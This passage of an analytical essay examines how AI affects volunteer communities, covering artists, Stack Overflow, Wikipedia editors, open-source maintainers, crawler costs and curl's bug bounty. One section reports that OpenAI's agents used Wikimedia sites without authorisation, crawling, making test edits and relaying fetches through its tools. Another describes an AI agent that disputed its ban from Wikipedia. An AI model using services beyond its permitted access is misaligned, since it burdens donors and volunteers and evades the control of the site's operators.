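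Individual artists have sometimes stated their grievances. KrASIA's *China finds itself in copyright storm as creatives protest issues* reports that a Chinese illustrator called Snowfish stopped updating his page on the social network Xiaohongshu, citing the site's unauthorised use of his works to train AI and its one-sided user agreement. Others act without explaining why, and artists who need customers can withhold art from a site while still advertising there. Anime News Network (2026) reports that Mokumokuren, who draws the manga *The Summer Hikaru Died*, began posting fewer pictures on X after it added an AI image-editing feature in December 2025. Some of the artist's drawings now appear only on the rival network Bluesky, but Mokumokuren still announces new releases on X.

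Contributors might respond to AI by giving more. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* models people who contribute to a public good alongside an AI system that is trained on their work and produces similar contributions. In the model, the AI gives people a stronger incentive to supply contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. On Pixiv, the illustrators most exposed to AI adapted in roughly this way, avoiding the themes that AI users favoured and drawing a wider range of characters, but illustrators as a whole still posted less. The model's contributors give because they want the public good, much like Andreoni's pure altruists, so its result may not hold for people who mind being used.

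### An experiment that could separate them

To tell resentment from fear, researchers would have to vary the use of people's work separately from the competition they face. Suppose that resentment at the use of their work reduces contributions by 10%, fear of competition reduces them by 15%, and the two effects add up. Contributions would then fall by 10% if people's work were used but they faced no competition, by 15% if they faced competition but their work were not used, and by 25% if both happened.

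| | AI tool does not compete with the contributor | AI tool competes with the contributor |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer does not use the contributor's work** | 0% | 15% |
| **Developer uses the contributor's work** | 10% | 25% |

A photographer might give pictures to a site whose owner uses them to train a model that spots diseased trees, which doesn't compete with the photographer's work. Another photographer might face competition from an image generator whose developer bought all its training pictures from someone else. A researcher who can compare only the 0% group with the 25% group knows that the effects of use and competition add up to 25 percentage points, but not how large each one is.

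Crediting the photographers could then distinguish hurt reciprocity from other objections. Credit does not reduce the competition they face, so if it brings people back, they were probably responding to how the developer had treated them. The researchers would have to assign the conditions at random. They would also have to count actual contributions for many months, because the blood donation studies found that what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do.

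*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) describes a Swiss experiment in which residents asked a chatbot about upcoming referendums and were then asked to donate their anonymised conversations to help train an open-source AI model. Some participants first saw a label describing the data, and some got a dashboard for choosing how researchers could use it. Participants who had the dashboard used it to restrict the use of their data. In written answers, people described donating as a way to improve AI tools, support democracy or help research. Like the volunteers in the Common Voice project, they knew what their data was for before they donated it. They were deciding about only one conversation, so the experiment can't show whether people keep contributing.

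The method that worked for Unsplash would be hard to apply to Wikipedia, because AI developers have used the whole encyclopedia and there are no unaffected editors to compare. Researchers could instead tell a random half of a group of editors how AI companies use the articles, then count everyone's edits for a year. Editors might reasonably object to an experiment that could drive some of them away.

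### From photographers to Wikipedia editors

The people in these four studies are probably more sensitive to AI than Wikipedia's editors, very few of whom have customers to lose to a chatbot. DeviantArt's artists can sell pictures and take commissions, and the best known can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month. Unsplash's photographers work for free, but many hope the exposure will bring them paid jobs. On Pixiv, artists who were selling their work cut back more than average.

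A picture is also one person's work, and that person may have spent years developing a style. Wikipedia articles have many authors, who write in a style meant to hide their differences, so an editor has less reason to feel that a chatbot is imitating them personally.

Contributors to Stack Overflow and open-source projects fall somewhere between artists and Wikipedia's contributors. Some of them build a reputation to attract employers, and AI now competes with them for the same work. Like the artists, they also have their names attached to their work. These communities should therefore see more withdrawal than Wikipedia, though we can't predict how much from the figures for artists.

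Premise 3 is that contributors who see AI companies' use of their work as taking without return contribute less. No study has measured both that belief and the behaviour in the same people. The closest finding is that artists on Lofter who disliked AI cut back more than others, but dislike of AI is broader than the belief in the premise. The Unsplash study supports the premise best, because people who had given their pictures away seem to have given fewer once the site offered them to AI developers, even if the fall was nearer a sixth than 40%. So the premise is probably true of some contributors, who mostly slow down or post elsewhere and rarely quit outright. Fear of competition explains part, and perhaps most, of the fall among artists. Among volunteers with nothing to sell, the fall is likely to be smaller than any of the headline figures.

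## Lost questions and lost readers

Artists and photographers posted less after AI systems used or imitated their work. Most people who have stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow probably did so simply because a chatbot now answers them. Wikipedia has also lost some readers to chatbots, but its number of editors began to fall about 15 years before ChatGPT.

### Displacement and the paradox of reuse

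Displacement involves no grievance. A programmer who now asks a chatbot instead of using Stack Overflow has no complaint against the site, and may be grateful to the people whose answers the chatbot was trained on.

Taraborelli, who then led research at the Wikimedia Foundation, described the paradox of reuse, in which a community loses visitors as outside systems make more use of its work. Search engines were the main example. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) explain in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that Google shows information from Wikipedia in boxes and summaries, so people who only want a date don't need to open the article. Some of these lost visitors would have become editors.

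A small example shows how slowly a loss of readers reduces the number of editors. Imagine an encyclopedia with a million readers a month and 500 regular editors. Each month, one reader in 100,000 becomes a regular editor and 2% of the regulars leave for ordinary reasons, so 10 join, 10 leave and the total stays at 500. Then chatbots take away 8% of the readers. Now only 9.2 people join each month, and the number of regulars falls towards 460, where arrivals and departures balance again. There are still 491 after a year and 472 after five years. The community eventually loses the same share of editors as of readers, but most of the loss comes years later, when few people would connect it with chatbots.

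Question-and-answer sites shrink faster, because a question is itself a contribution and nobody can answer a question that nobody has asked.

### Signs that separate displacement from withdrawal

Besides who leaves first and which topics they leave, it helps to know when people leave and where they go.

| | Displacement | Withdrawal over AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who leaves first** | People who came for an answer | Committed contributors with a lot of work on the site |
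| **When** | Soon after a good substitute appears | After news of AI training, a licensing deal or a quarrel |
| **Which topics** | Those that chatbots handle well | Any topic whose contributors object |
| **Where they go** | To a chatbot | To another site or a blog, or nowhere |

These signs are most useful in the first months. Once people stop asking questions, the experts who answered them have less to do, so they will leave under either explanation. Differences between topics are also ambiguous, because chatbots do best on the subjects volunteers have written about most, and the volunteers who wrote about them also have the most to resent.

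### Stack Overflow's questions

Programmers asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). They had asked 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. The table combines yearly totals from PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, with the share of developers who reported using AI tools in Stack Overflow's annual survey, taken from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

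| Year | Questions | Change | Developers using AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak) | 2,183,926 | – | – |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −4% a year | – |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% a year | – |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% | 44% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% | 62% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% | 79% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | −81% if the pace had held | – |

These totals leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper. Counts for recent months are also unreliable. In August 2026 PPC Land reported 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July, which looked like a small recovery. When Cornelißen queried the site's database in October, it returned 1,705 for June and 1,175 for July, a decline.

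The decline began well before ChatGPT. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If they had kept falling at that rate, the site would have received about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number, and about two-fifths of the loss since 2022 would have happened anyway. That share is smaller if the drop after 2020 was partly a return to normal after questions rose for a year during the pandemic.

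Many people blame the older decline on the site's treatment of newcomers. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, of which 49% met an obstacle such as closure, silence or an unexplained negative score. Newcomers who gave up for this reason withdrew because of other users, not AI companies.

The survey figures allow a rough check on displacement. If every developer who started using AI tools had stopped asking questions, and everyone else had kept asking at the 2022 rate, Stack Overflow would have received about 750,000 questions in 2023, 510,000 in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. The real totals were 789,000, 399,000 and 109,000. The estimate is close for 2023 but too high for 2024, and the real total for 2025 was well under half the estimate.

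The older decline explains part of the gap. Another part may come from people having less reason to ask questions as fewer remain to answer them. Conditional cooperators, who contribute when others do, would speed this up even if no one resented an AI company. Some of the gap could come from contributors withdrawing over AI, but we cannot tell how much from the yearly totals.

### The months after ChatGPT came out

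To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the older decline, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics sites, because early versions of ChatGPT were bad at advanced mathematics. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer questions and answers than it would have had if it had followed the same trend as the other sites. By the end of April 2023, the gap had reached about 25%.

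The researchers consider 25% a minimum, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians also used ChatGPT. The estimated fall in questions alone is 10%, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, published in *Information Systems Research*, estimates that questions fell by 14% on average and by 28% by May 2023. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a third approach, comparing activity in the 50 most popular topics with the same months a year earlier, and also found a marked drop in questions. They estimate that daily visits to the site fell by about a million, or 12%, so the site also lost people who only came to read. The three studies make different comparisons, so a flaw in one is unlikely to explain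 all the results.

### Who left, and where they went

The timing fits displacement by ChatGPT. The gap between Stack Overflow and the comparison sites began to widen steadily about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, months before the moderators' strike and more than a year before the OpenAI deal. Weekly questions and answers fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, then took another year to reach 30,000. The strike came during that slower year, so it probably added little to the fall. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against attributing the whole decline since 2022 to AI, because the strike and the site's changing rules on AI-written posts may also have lowered the totals.

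The differences between topics also fit the explanation that people took their questions to AI. Questions about Python and JavaScript, which millions of programmers use, fell more than average. Questions about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on graphics chips, seem to have risen, because more people were building AI software. Across 69 programming topics, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the more public code a language had, the more its questions tended to fall (correlation −0.45). Burtch and colleagues found little change for tools such as Docker and Amazon's cloud services, where the answer often depends on how a company has set up its computers. A contributor who objected to AI training would have little reason to stop answering questions about Python but continue with Docker.

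The evidence on who left first is more mixed. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions became older on average, which suggests that newer users left first. The *Information Systems Research* study likewise found larger effects among inexperienced users. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who grouped posts by how many times the author had posted before, got a different pattern:

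| Author's earlier posts | Fall in posts relative to the comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

The disagreement may come partly from the measures. Someone who asked one question last month and now uses ChatGPT has a new account but counts as "1 to 10" in the table. Still, the figures do not show committed contributors leaving in large numbers. If withdrawal had been the main cause of the decline, the top contributors should have cut back most, but they cut back less than the two groups below them.

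Experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions, as protesters might. But the researchers suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer developers were there to notice a good answer. The number of answers per question also barely changed. Totals in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) work out at 1.28 in the year to May 2022 and 1.25 in the following year, half of which came after ChatGPT's release. If many answerers had stopped in protest while others kept asking, the ratio should have dropped sharply.

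Experts may have left in larger numbers since then. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reports research concluding that AI pushed expert contributors off Stack Overflow. This is weaker evidence of withdrawal than it would have been in 2023, because by 2026 experts who still visited the site would have found few questions to answer.

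Most of the departing users seem to have gone to AI tools. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% said they visited the site less often for simple questions. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published by Stack Overflow, says more than 30,000 people answered. The company gave the 64% figure in a reply to predictions of its death, reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), and added that developers also came to check answers written by AI. The survey did not reach people who had lost all interest in the site, so the share among all programmers is probably higher.

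Reddit groups that discuss the same programming languages as Stack Overflow neither shrank nor grew noticeably in the months that Burtch and colleagues studied. Departing Stack Overflow users therefore did not move there in large numbers. The result also counts against the idea that users withdrew because their work was exploited, since AI developers trained on Reddit posts too and Reddit's members had much the same cause for complaint. Burtch and colleagues think friendships and conversation protected Reddit, because a chatbot is a poor substitute for company. But the Reddit groups also discuss news and careers, so ChatGPT could replace a smaller share of their posts.

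### The questions that remain

If chatbots took only the easy questions, Stack Overflow would become smaller but more useful. Researchers disagree on whether this happened. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in the votes that posts received, and concluded that ChatGPT displaced good questions along with bad ones. The *Information Systems Research* study found a substantial rise in the average quality of questions, partly because simple ones disappeared and partly because people who had already consulted ChatGPT wrote better ones.

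*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* finds that questions became longer and harder after ChatGPT's release, but only slightly. Six months after the release, their length had risen by 6% of a standard deviation. Burtch and colleagues found more long words, a crude sign of complexity. Knowledge at Wharton describes work by Neha Sharma and a colleague named Li, who looked for questions that combined subject labels for the first time, such as two tools nobody had asked about together. These rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month.

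All these studies use data from before 2024, when the site still had tens of thousands of questions a month. A few hundred hard questions a month may still be worth having, but they can't cover the subjects that two million a year once did.

### Wikipedia's readers

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Total visits still rose, PPC Land notes, because crawler traffic grew by more than human traffic fell. The Foundation found the decline after improving how it tells crawlers from humans, and a stricter test can by itself lower the human count.

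AI summaries in search results probably explain only part of the fall. The University of Washington's 5% estimate, which Google disputes, covers only visits from search, so the estimated loss is less than 5% of all visits. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks to outside sites by 39.8% when they appeared. Both results can be right, because Google shows a summary for only some searches and the experiment covered every kind of site.

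Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, tested whether articles lose readers when a chatbot can produce similar text. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of 2023, write encyclopedia articles under the titles of popular Wikipedia articles created since 2020, and scored how closely each resembled the original. They then compared readership of the half it imitated best with that of the other half, in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

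Among articles up to six months old, those that ChatGPT imitated well had about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the trend in the others. They also had about seven fewer edits a month, but this could be due to chance. Among articles more than ten months old, there was no clear effect on edits.

Views of the articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well barely changed. They were lower than expected mostly because other articles gained readers. GPT-3.5 had learned from text up to September 2021, so it could not imitate articles on later events. A busier year for news could therefore have produced the same gap even if no readers had moved to ChatGPT. An earlier study of Wikipedia as a whole found no significant drop in activity after ChatGPT's release.

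### Wikipedia's editors

Editing on the English Wikipedia peaked around 2007. According to Reeves and colleagues, monthly edits to articles have since fallen by about 55% and the number of people making them by about 69%. New registrations have been falling since 2016. Both declines began years before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots can't have started them.

In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues (2013) attribute Wikipedia's loss of editors to the way it handled rapid growth. As newcomers and vandals arrived in large numbers, editors wrote more rules and built tools to undo edits quickly. These tools also removed many good-faith edits by newcomers, and people whose first edits were undone were less likely to stay. As on Stack Overflow, people withdrew because of how other volunteers treated them.

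Reeves and colleagues also found that edits to the pages where editors set policy fell by 22% relative to article edits immediately after ChatGPT's release, and edits to the pages where they discuss policy fell by 25%. They found no lasting change in either trend. Because they compared both with article editing, their method cannot detect a fall in article editing itself or an equal fall in all kinds of editing.

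One of their results may hint at such a fall. The number of newcomers who wrote on articles' discussion pages rose by 44% relative to the number who edited articles. The ratio alone doesn't show whether more newcomers joined discussions or fewer edited articles.

So far there is little sign that Wikipedia's committed editors have left over AI. The most active 1% were doing a growing share of the work, the opposite of what we would expect if they were withdrawing. The loss of readers may still reduce the number of contributors later. Reeves and colleagues cite a study by Wagner and Jiang that found a significant link between how many people read Wikipedia and how many contribute.

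### Whether a smaller audience lowers effort

Readers may matter to editors even if those readers would never have become editors themselves. The best test comes from China, where the government blocked Wikipedia in October 2005. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still reach the Chinese-language edition, but many of their readers and fellow editors had lost access. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu (2011) found that the editors who still had access cut their contributions by 42.8% on average.

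Pure altruism can't easily explain this. In Andreoni's model, an altruist gives more when others give less, and the block had removed many of the others. Zhang and Zhu conclude that editors get a social benefit from contributing, which grows with the number of people around them. Editors who seemed to value that benefit most also cut back most, though none of them had a grievance against the missing readers.

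The block is an imperfect guide to the effect of chatbots on editing. It removed fellow editors and readers together, so Zhang and Zhu could not measure the effect of losing readers alone. It also reduced the audience by far more than an 8% fall in page views would. If the block removed between half and four-fifths of the audience, and effort falls in proportion to audience, an 8% loss would reduce editing by about 4% to 7%. The real effect could be smaller, because editors will almost certainly notice a national block but may never notice a gradual fall in readers.

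People who read Wikipedia through a chatbot still benefit from it, unlike the readers behind the block. An editor who cares about informing people loses nothing if the chatbot repeats the article accurately, but one who enjoys thanks, corrections and arguments does lose something, because the chatbot's users don't write on the discussion page.

### Open-source software without visitors

A maintainer can lose contact with users while the number of users grows. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program to an AI agent, which writes it and chooses which open-source packages (ready-made pieces of code) to use. The person may never learn the packages' names, read their documentation or report a bug.

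*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of open source development when people use packages through AI agents. In the model, developers learn how good a package is only after they have spent time writing it. They then release it if they expect enough in return to cover the cost of documenting and maintaining it. That return comes from people who use the package directly and may then offer the developer a job, hire them as a consultant or buy a paid version. People who use it through an agent bring the developer nothing.

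In the model, agents encourage developers by making new software cheaper to write, and discourage them by cutting the return from each user. If 70% of use goes through agents, writing a package costs about 12% less. That saving is enough to make up for an 11% fall in the return per user, but the return falls by 70%. The table extends the example, using the formulas and preferred parameter values of Koren and colleagues.

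| Share of use through agents | Fall in the return per user | Fall that cheaper development could offset | Fall in users' total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 7% | 23% |
| 70% | 70% | 11% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 21% | 58% |

Agents make each package easier to use, but users end up worse off because developers release fewer packages. The number released falls by the same percentage as the return per user. If only developers used AI and everyone else still dealt with the packages directly, developers would write about 16% more packages at the same 70% share, and the ones they released would be slightly better.

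Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, looks like a real case. Downloads have risen steadily, while people ask fewer questions about it on Stack Overflow. Its creator reports that visits to the documentation are down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue is down close to 80%. This can happen without anyone feeling exploited, because a company that finds customers through its documentation loses sales when people stop reading it.

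The model's result depends on the assumption that maintainers earn nothing from people who use agents. Koren and colleagues calculate that, with 70% of use going through agents, developers would write as many packages as before if about 84% of their return came from sources that don't depend on who reads the documentation, such as company contracts and grants. They think few projects come near that figure. The model's estimate of how easily one package can replace another comes from a study of video games, because nobody had estimated this for open-source software.

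Maintainers in the model are like a consultant who answers questions on Stack Overflow to attract clients. Many real contributors say they enjoy the work or need the software themselves, and agents don't directly remove either reason. But a programmer who needs a tool can now have an agent write one in an afternoon, and may never think of improving or releasing a package that others could use.

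## The work and cost that AI puts on volunteers

Open-source maintainers hear from fewer of their users but receive more machine-written bug reports and code. Reading a worthless report takes a volunteer's time, and serving pages to crawlers takes computing power. AI companies therefore can't argue that nobody loses anything, as they could about copying an article, which leaves the original intact.

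### What crawlers cost

When someone opens a Wikipedia article, the Wikimedia Foundation keeps a copy in the data centre nearest to that reader and serves it to the next people who ask. An article that nobody nearby has opened lately has to come from the core data centre, which costs more. People tend to read the same popular pages, while crawlers go through everything. Mueller and colleagues report that bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On these figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

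Crawlers also use up capacity that the Foundation keeps for busy days. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, which slowed pages for some readers. The Foundation's engineers say that crawlers downloading images had already reduced the room for such surges. In slides presented in July 2025, Wikimedia added that big news also makes human traffic harder to serve, because editors keep changing the article and each change makes the stored copies out of date.

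Donors pay for Wikipedia's servers, and paid staff do most of the work of blocking crawlers. *Mining the commons*, an essay on the Wikimedia Foundation's deals with technology companies, describes Wikipedia as "an involuntary data centre for Big Tech". Crawlers burden volunteers more directly in small open-source projects, where the person who writes the code may also run the website. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many such projects struggle with crawlers, and readprocessor's *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable* mentions code repositories that slow down or crash while their bandwidth bills rise.

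HaeB, the *Signpost* writer who defends the right to copy Wikipedia, thinks the Foundation caused part of the problem. Anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which strains the servers much less than fetching pages one by one. But as of April 2025, the Foundation had not published a bulk copy of Wikimedia Commons, its library of 144 million images and other files, for over a decade. Mueller replied that companies also scrape material they could download in bulk, and probably prefer a single tool that works on every site. A bulk copy of the images would therefore help, but it wouldn't stop the crawling.

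In June 2026, Jimmy Wales said Wikipedia was starting to block crawlers that misbehave (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Blocking tools can also shut out legitimate visitors, as readprocessor points out. Readers who can't open a page usually leave without telling anyone, so they are hard to count.

Limits on download speed affect volunteers as well as AI companies. In April 2025 the Foundation asked anyone downloading images automatically to stay below 25 megabits per second. If the files on Commons average four megabytes, copying them all at that speed would take almost six years. The Foundation said it would allow exceptions, but volunteers who want to leave with a copy of the whole library would need its permission to download faster.

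### The agents that OpenAI lost track of

In October 2026 the Foundation announced that AI agents run by OpenAI had been active on its sites without authorisation. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents crawled millions of pages, made test edits in areas that readers don't see, and tried to fetch data from other websites through two Wikimedia tools. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that lets researchers and programmers search Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts.

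The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026). The Foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised any data. OpenAI said it appreciated the findings and was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

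The volunteers agreed to the reuse of their text under an open licence, but that does not give anyone the right to use the sites' servers as a relay. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, complained about the cost of the traffic and the effort of finding out who ran the agents. She wants AI companies at least to make their systems easy for nonprofit sites to identify.

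### Why checking costs more than writing

Suppose a careful programmer takes five hours to find and describe a security flaw, and a volunteer takes one hour to check the report. Someone with a chatbot can spend five minutes producing a report that looks as good, but the volunteer still needs an hour to check it. At that rate, 100 minutes of one person's time can create 20 hours of work for volunteers.

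The next table shows a project whose volunteers have 20 hours a week between them. They normally receive ten reports, six of which describe real flaws, and spend any spare time writing code. False machine-made reports then start to arrive. The volunteers can't tell which reports are false without checking them, so they take them in random order.

| False machine-made reports per week | Hours needed to check everything | Hours left for writing code | Real flaws confirmed |
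|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 1.2 |

At first the project loses only the time its members would have spent on their own code, which is probably the work they enjoy most. Later it starts to miss real flaws, and users become less safe even though more reports are coming in.

The example assumes that volunteers can't spot a false report quickly, and maintainers say they often can't. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, collected such statements from open-source projects. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, described submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". FastAPI's maintainers, who develop a toolkit for building web services, called low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort".

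AI-generated submissions also weaken a reason for helping newcomers. A maintainer who corrects a beginner's code may gain a colleague, which is why Lamb used to review newcomers' work first. But a beginner who only passes the comments to a chatbot learns nothing from them. Maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for mistakes, complained of "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance".

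Experienced contributors also add to the pressure. A member of the technical committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, submitted 19,000 lines of code made with Anthropic's Claude Code. More than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on perhaps 30 billion devices and other installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, set up a bug bounty in April 2019, which paid people who reported real security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on his website, he announced that it would stop on 31 January 2026 in order to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

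Before giving up, Stenberg required reporters to say whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed some in public, which helped a little. In his slides, Stenberg estimates that 30% to 70% of submissions are invented or worthless AI reports, but he warns that the exact rate is hard to assess. In the example above, the project with 30 false machine-made reports has a rate of 75%, slightly above this range.

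curl's bug bounty was part of the problem. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a reward was good reason to send in a report that took five minutes to write, but little reason to send in one that took five hours. For each report that earned a reward, volunteers had to spend time on 99 that didn't. Ending the bounty removed that incentive, but also a reason for skilled people to look for real flaws.

AI was also finding real flaws. A Swedish news site quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reported that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. His project works with companies that sell AI tools for analysing code.

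Later in 2026 he wrote on daniel.haxx.se that from about March the worthless reports had given way to "high quality chaos". This is one maintainer's account of one project, and the end of the bounty may have driven away the worst reporters at about the time that the models improved. But his account suggests that better AI changes the workload without removing it. A true report makes curl's users safer, but it takes more of a volunteer's time than a false one because somebody has to fix the flaw.

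### Generated text on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors face a similar imbalance. A chatbot can write an article with a full set of references in a minute, while an editor has to check that each reference exists and supports the text. Editors of the English edition set up WikiProject AI Cleanup in late 2023. In August 2025 they agreed that administrators could delete some machine-written pages without the usual discussion if the pages contained clear signs such as invented sources or sentences addressed to the chatbot's user. This saves time on the most careless cases, but a person who deletes those sentences before posting can avoid the rule.

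With AI agents, volunteers also have to find out who is responsible. Gizmodo describes an agent that editors banned from Wikipedia. Its owner, Jacobs, called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to find out who was operating the agent. The agent complained about the ban in writing, but Jacobs admitted that he "might have suggested" the topic. The volunteer editors had to deal with the agent's edits, its complaint and its owner.

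Wales told AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly. He calls the invented statements in AI text "very, very bad" even in newer models. He thinks agents could help by alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. This would save editors some searching and leave the writing to them.

### Copilot and the core developers

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, tried to measure how AI tools shift work within open-source projects. They studied the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub released a preview to selected users in June 2021. It supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as C and Java.

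The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare work in the two sets of languages across 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, from a year before the release to a year after. Projects in the supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests than expected. People also made 2.4% more corrections to pull requests after submitting them, even after adjusting for the larger number of pull requests. This increase was close to zero at first and between 4% and 10% from the fifth month after the release.

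Xu and colleagues then divided 1,699 contributors into four groups by how much they had done before the release. The table shows the estimated change in three kinds of activity. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code.

| Contributors, by earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1% |
| Second quarter | +12% | +8% | +1% |
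| Third quarter | −4% | +4% | −1% |
| Most active quarter (the core) | −19% | +7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more and moved core developers from writing code to reviewing it. The growth in contributions from the least active people is clear. The increase in reviews is less certain, because the true change could be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 14% rise. There is firmer evidence that core developers reviewed code in about 5% more projects.

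The extra reviews are also too few to explain the drop in commits. The researchers estimate that each core developer did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would have to be very long to take as much time as 164 commits. Core developers submitted no fewer pull requests, so some may have put the same work into fewer, larger commits.

Like the busiest Unsplash photographers, the core developers may have been due to slow down anyway, and the least active people due to do more. The comparison group corrects for this only if the researchers compared busy contributors with equally busy ones in the other languages, and the paper's formulas leave it unclear whether they did. These shifts could produce much of the pattern in the commits column, but they would not produce the rise in reviews.

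Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, so they chose Microsoft's projects because its staff were the most likely to have access. Many of the core developers were therefore probably doing a paid job and, unlike unpaid maintainers, could not simply stop reviewing. Copilot was also far weaker than the agents of 2026, which write and submit whole pull requests, so the study probably understates how many submissions a project now receives. It is weak evidence about the quality of those submissions, because newer tools make fewer mistakes.

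### What projects have done about it

Yang and colleagues examined the explicit public rules that 67 open-source projects and organisations had on AI-generated contributions in February 2026. They found 37 of these among the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub and the other 30 by following links from those 37. Half of the repositories with rules had adopted them since about November 2025.

| Approach | Projects | Example |
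|---|---|---|
| Allow AI under special conditions | 40 | llama.cpp, a program for running language models, requires contributors to disclose AI use |
| Refuse AI-generated contributions | 14 | QEMU, which imitates computer hardware in software, refuses them because their copyright status is unsettled |
| Judge all contributions by the same standard | 13 | Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, asks for accountability and doesn't police tools |

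The groups overlap, since 23 of the 67 combine more than one approach. The numbers also don't measure how common each approach is among open-source projects, because the researchers looked for projects that had rules. Even among the most popular repositories, fewer than one in twenty had any rules.

Bans on AI-written code mainly address legal risk. The NetBSD operating system project presumes that such code is "tainted", a legal objection that would apply even if the code were perfect and took no time to review. Projects worried about their reviewers' time use other rules. Jaeger, which traces faults in large systems, limits how many pull requests a newcomer may have open at once. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, wants contributors to agree on the problem before they submit code. Kornia, an image-processing library, requires a record of the tests the contributor ran.

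Most of these rules move work from the reviewer back to the contributor, so they also discourage some beginners who would have written the code themselves. An agent can now open an issue, run the tests and paste in the results, so such hurdles work less well against machines than against people. Rules that make checking faster should stay useful longer. llama.cpp requires anyone who reports a security flaw to include a working demonstration of it, which a maintainer can run in minutes, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In the worked example, cutting the check from an hour to ten minutes would let the volunteers check all 100 reports in under 17 hours.

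Yang and colleagues did not test whether the rules work or projects enforce them. curl's experience with disclosure suggests that people who hope to gain something from a report will not admit to using AI, so a rule that relies on honesty mostly slows down honest contributors.

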